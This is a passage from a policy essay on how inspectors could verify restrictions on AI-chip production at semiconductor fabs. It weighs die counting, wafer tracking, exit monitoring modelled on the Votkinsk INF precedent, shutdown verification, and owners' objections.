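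The owner could also stop the traffic while inspectors were there, which would add only a day or two to a process that takes months. Unannounced visits are therefore a poor check on this kind of sharing. Inspectors would do better to seal the doors that wafers never need to use and put a camera or counter on the rest. If the owner had declared that no wafers moved between the buildings, a single pod passing through a door would be enough for a finding, as the undeclared connection was at Fordow.

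This check depends on watching every door. Staff need emergency exits, and technicians must bring in spare parts and remove waste, so an owner would have many chances to argue for an exception.

### Accelerators under a phone chip's name

A phone-chip line can make accelerators without any change to the building, so inspectors would have to look at the wafers. They could tell the two products apart by counting the dies, even on an unfinished wafer, because a wafer holds about 600 phone chips but only about 60 accelerators.

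Suppose the owner switches 5% of new lots to accelerators the day after a visit. Inspectors return after 30 and 60 days and open 50 pods each time. As in the earlier example, the first visit has about a 61% chance of finding a prohibited lot, and the second has about 85%. Together, they have about a 94% chance of catching the owner before the first accelerator wafer is finished.

If a more patient owner kept to 1% of new lots, the chance would fall to about 43%, and the fab would make enough wafers for 7,600 working accelerator dies a month. These figures also assume that inspectors choose from every pod in the building and that the owner can't remove any pods after the inspectors arrive.

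Checking reticles would be of limited help because the owner could keep most of the prohibited ones off site. If a store held 4,000 reticles and 80 of them belonged to a disguised accelerator, inspectors who examined 100 at random would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one of the 80. But if all the prohibited lots moved through the fab together, the owner would need each of those reticles there for only a day or two. The wafers also carry the pattern, and they have to stay in the fab.

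An owner could defeat the die count by dividing the accelerator into small dies. Inspectors would then have to compare the circuits with the sealed reference images. That comparison would also fail if the owner had registered the accelerator as a phone processor from the start, because the wafers would match the declared design.

Someone therefore has to examine each design when the owner first declares it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country review chip designs under strict security and test randomly chosen chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that analysts can infer some of a chip's performance by studying its design or taking a finished chip apart. It also proposes working with the makers of chip-design software, because designers need a package of data specific to the fab that will make their chip. A fab that was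 helping its customer cheat could hand over this data privately, so this check works better against a dishonest customer than against a dishonest fab.

### Wafers that leave early

An owner could also send wafers to an undeclared plant to have the dies packaged with memory. This would matter most under an agreement like MIRI's, which lets fabs make AI chips if someone tracks them. The wafers could match the owner's declaration exactly, and the violation would begin when they left the tracking system.

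Wafers usually carry a laser-marked serial number, so inspectors could compare the numbers that leave the fab with those that reach the packaging plant. They wouldn't have to accept the 1% discrepancy that US rules allow for memory stacks, which would let 200 wafers a month go missing from a fab that ships 20,000.

The owner's best excuse would be scrap, because every fab breaks or rejects some wafers. Inspectors could require the owner to keep the pieces until the next visit and then weigh them. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, so 200 scrapped wafers should leave more than 25 kg of silicon. Inspectors would still need to check some of the pieces for patterns, because the owner could substitute blank wafers.

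A matching count also wouldn't help if the receiving plant joined in the deception. TSMC knew where it had sent Sophgo's dies, but they still reached Huawei. Inspectors would have to follow the dies through packaging to their final user, which goes well beyond checking a fab's design.

### Watching the exits, as at Votkinsk

Inspectors could avoid seeing most of the fab's secrets by staying outside and checking everything that leaves. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and also assembled the SS-25, which remained legal. The Americans needed to know that the plant had stopped making the SS-20 while it continued to assemble the SS-25, and inspectors at a fab with two products would face the same problem.

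Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants around the clock, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). The Soviet inspectors went to a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. At Votkinsk, the Americans patrolled a 4.7 km perimeter and monitored every road vehicle and railcar that left, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. They had no right to enter the plant, and they worked in pairs, with Soviet escorts present whenever they took a measurement.

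The Americans told the missiles apart with an X-ray system called CargoScan, which measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage. A dispute over whether the machine was ready led to the "Votkinsk missile crisis" of March 1990, as The Moscow Times' *The curious incident of the cat and the missile* calls it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides settled it within weeks by changing the equipment and procedures to meet Soviet concerns, without reducing what the treaty allowed CargoScan to do. Inspectors stayed until May 2001.

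Counting dies could serve the same purpose at a fab. At 20,000 wafers a month, about 27 lots would leave each day. If inspectors took ten minutes to check one wafer from each lot, a day's lots would take four and a half hours. They would catch the patient owner who diverted 1% of production and mixed whole lots of accelerators with the phone chips, unless the accelerator dies were small. They would not need to see the tools, recipes or layout.

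A wafer is much easier to smuggle than a missile. At Votkinsk, inspectors could concentrate on vehicles large enough to carry a missile. A thousand wafers weigh 128 kg and fit in 40 boxes, so inspectors at a fab would have to search staff, rubbish, chemical drums and crates of spare parts. The owner could also keep the accelerators inside the fab until the country left the treaty, then release them all at once. Stockpiling 5% of production for a year would yield about 450,000 working dies.

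Permanent monitoring would also need many more people. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make cutting-edge AI chips. At Votkinsk's maximum of 30 inspectors per plant, they would need up to 600 inspectors. If four inspectors spent three days at each plant every month instead, the visits would take about 2,900 inspector-days a year, enough work for roughly 15 people, not counting travel and analysis. A sensible compromise might be to install cameras and counters at the exits and have inspectors visit monthly to check the instruments and to open pods inside the plant.

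### Closing a fab and proving it

A fab that makes nothing is the simplest to verify. Barnett and colleagues gave verifiable shutdown a "high" readiness rating, meaning it faces no technological hurdles, and suggested satellite images and electricity monitoring as evidence. They also describe a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips, which they think rival states could easily verify for themselves.

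That is probably right for a fab that has been cold for months. It is less certain for one whose owner hopes to restart it soon, because the air filters and many pumps would keep running to protect the tools, and from a distance the fab might look much like one at low output. Inspectors could seal the scanners, since no advanced wafer can get far without lithography, and visit occasionally to check the seals. If the owner removed or dismantled the scanners, even those visits could become rare.

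Shutting down a fab would hurt everyone who needs its other products far more than inspecting it would. Closing a line like SMIC's would stop production of phone processors as well as accelerators. A government that banned only the accelerators would still have to inspect a running fab.

Shutdown may be more useful as the penalty for a failed inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten treat halting production as the fallback if tracking fails, and MIRI's draft would require it. An owner who refused to open a room would then lose production until inspectors had seen it. Iran, by contrast, could keep its new connection at Fordow just by declaring it. Other governments would still have to enforce the shutdown, and they might hesitate if their own companies depended on the chips.

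### What owners and sceptics would object to

Fab owners would probably object first that inspections could expose trade secrets. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that similar concerns about proprietary information contributed to the rejection of a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention.

A die count, a sealed reference image and a match-or-no-match comparison would each reveal fairly little. CargoScan is an encouraging precedent because the two sides found a measurement that distinguished the missiles without showing inspectors everything inside. But the owner of a fab that makes small dies would have to let someone compare the actual circuits. In that case, the owner's secrecy would conflict with the inspectors' confidence, and the treaty would have to specify which takes priority.

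Contamination is a more practical worry, since a speck of dust can ruin a die. But fabs already admit service engineers in protective suits, and wafers spend most of their time in sealed pods. Inspectors could view a wafer through a camera inside a small clean cabinet. They would have to supply the camera themselves, for the same reason the American team in 1981 wouldn't rely on the operator's video. If each of 12 visits a year ruined one $10,000 wafer, the yearly cost would be $120,000, at a fab that makes about $200 million worth of wafers a month.

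Owners would also say that their tools change too often for any baseline to last. If a fab with 500 tools added or replaced 5% of them a year, the tool list would change about twice a month, which inspectors could manage. Recipes change far more often, so recipe changes should not require notice. Owners could still use maintenance as an excuse for unusual activity. Inspectors could partly address this by sealing the openings where wafers enter an idle tool, since technicians could still repair it from behind.

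*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) questions the nuclear comparison more broadly, arguing that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, while AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent. This is a serious problem for inspecting AI models, but much less so for inspecting fabs, which contain tools, reticles and wafers that people can count. The small number of fabs also makes monitoring easier, and *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to keep the supply chain concentrated partly for this reason. The IAEA, by comparison, monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues.

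Baker identifies a harder problem, which is that AI has no obvious counterpart to the tiny particles that enrichment scatters. A swipe can pick up those particles and reveal HEU that the operator has already removed. A scanner that has exposed a thousand accelerator wafers can return to phone chips with nothing on its surfaces to show that it exposed them, so inspectors who arrive after the last lot has left would have to rely on the fab's records or find the chips elsewhere.
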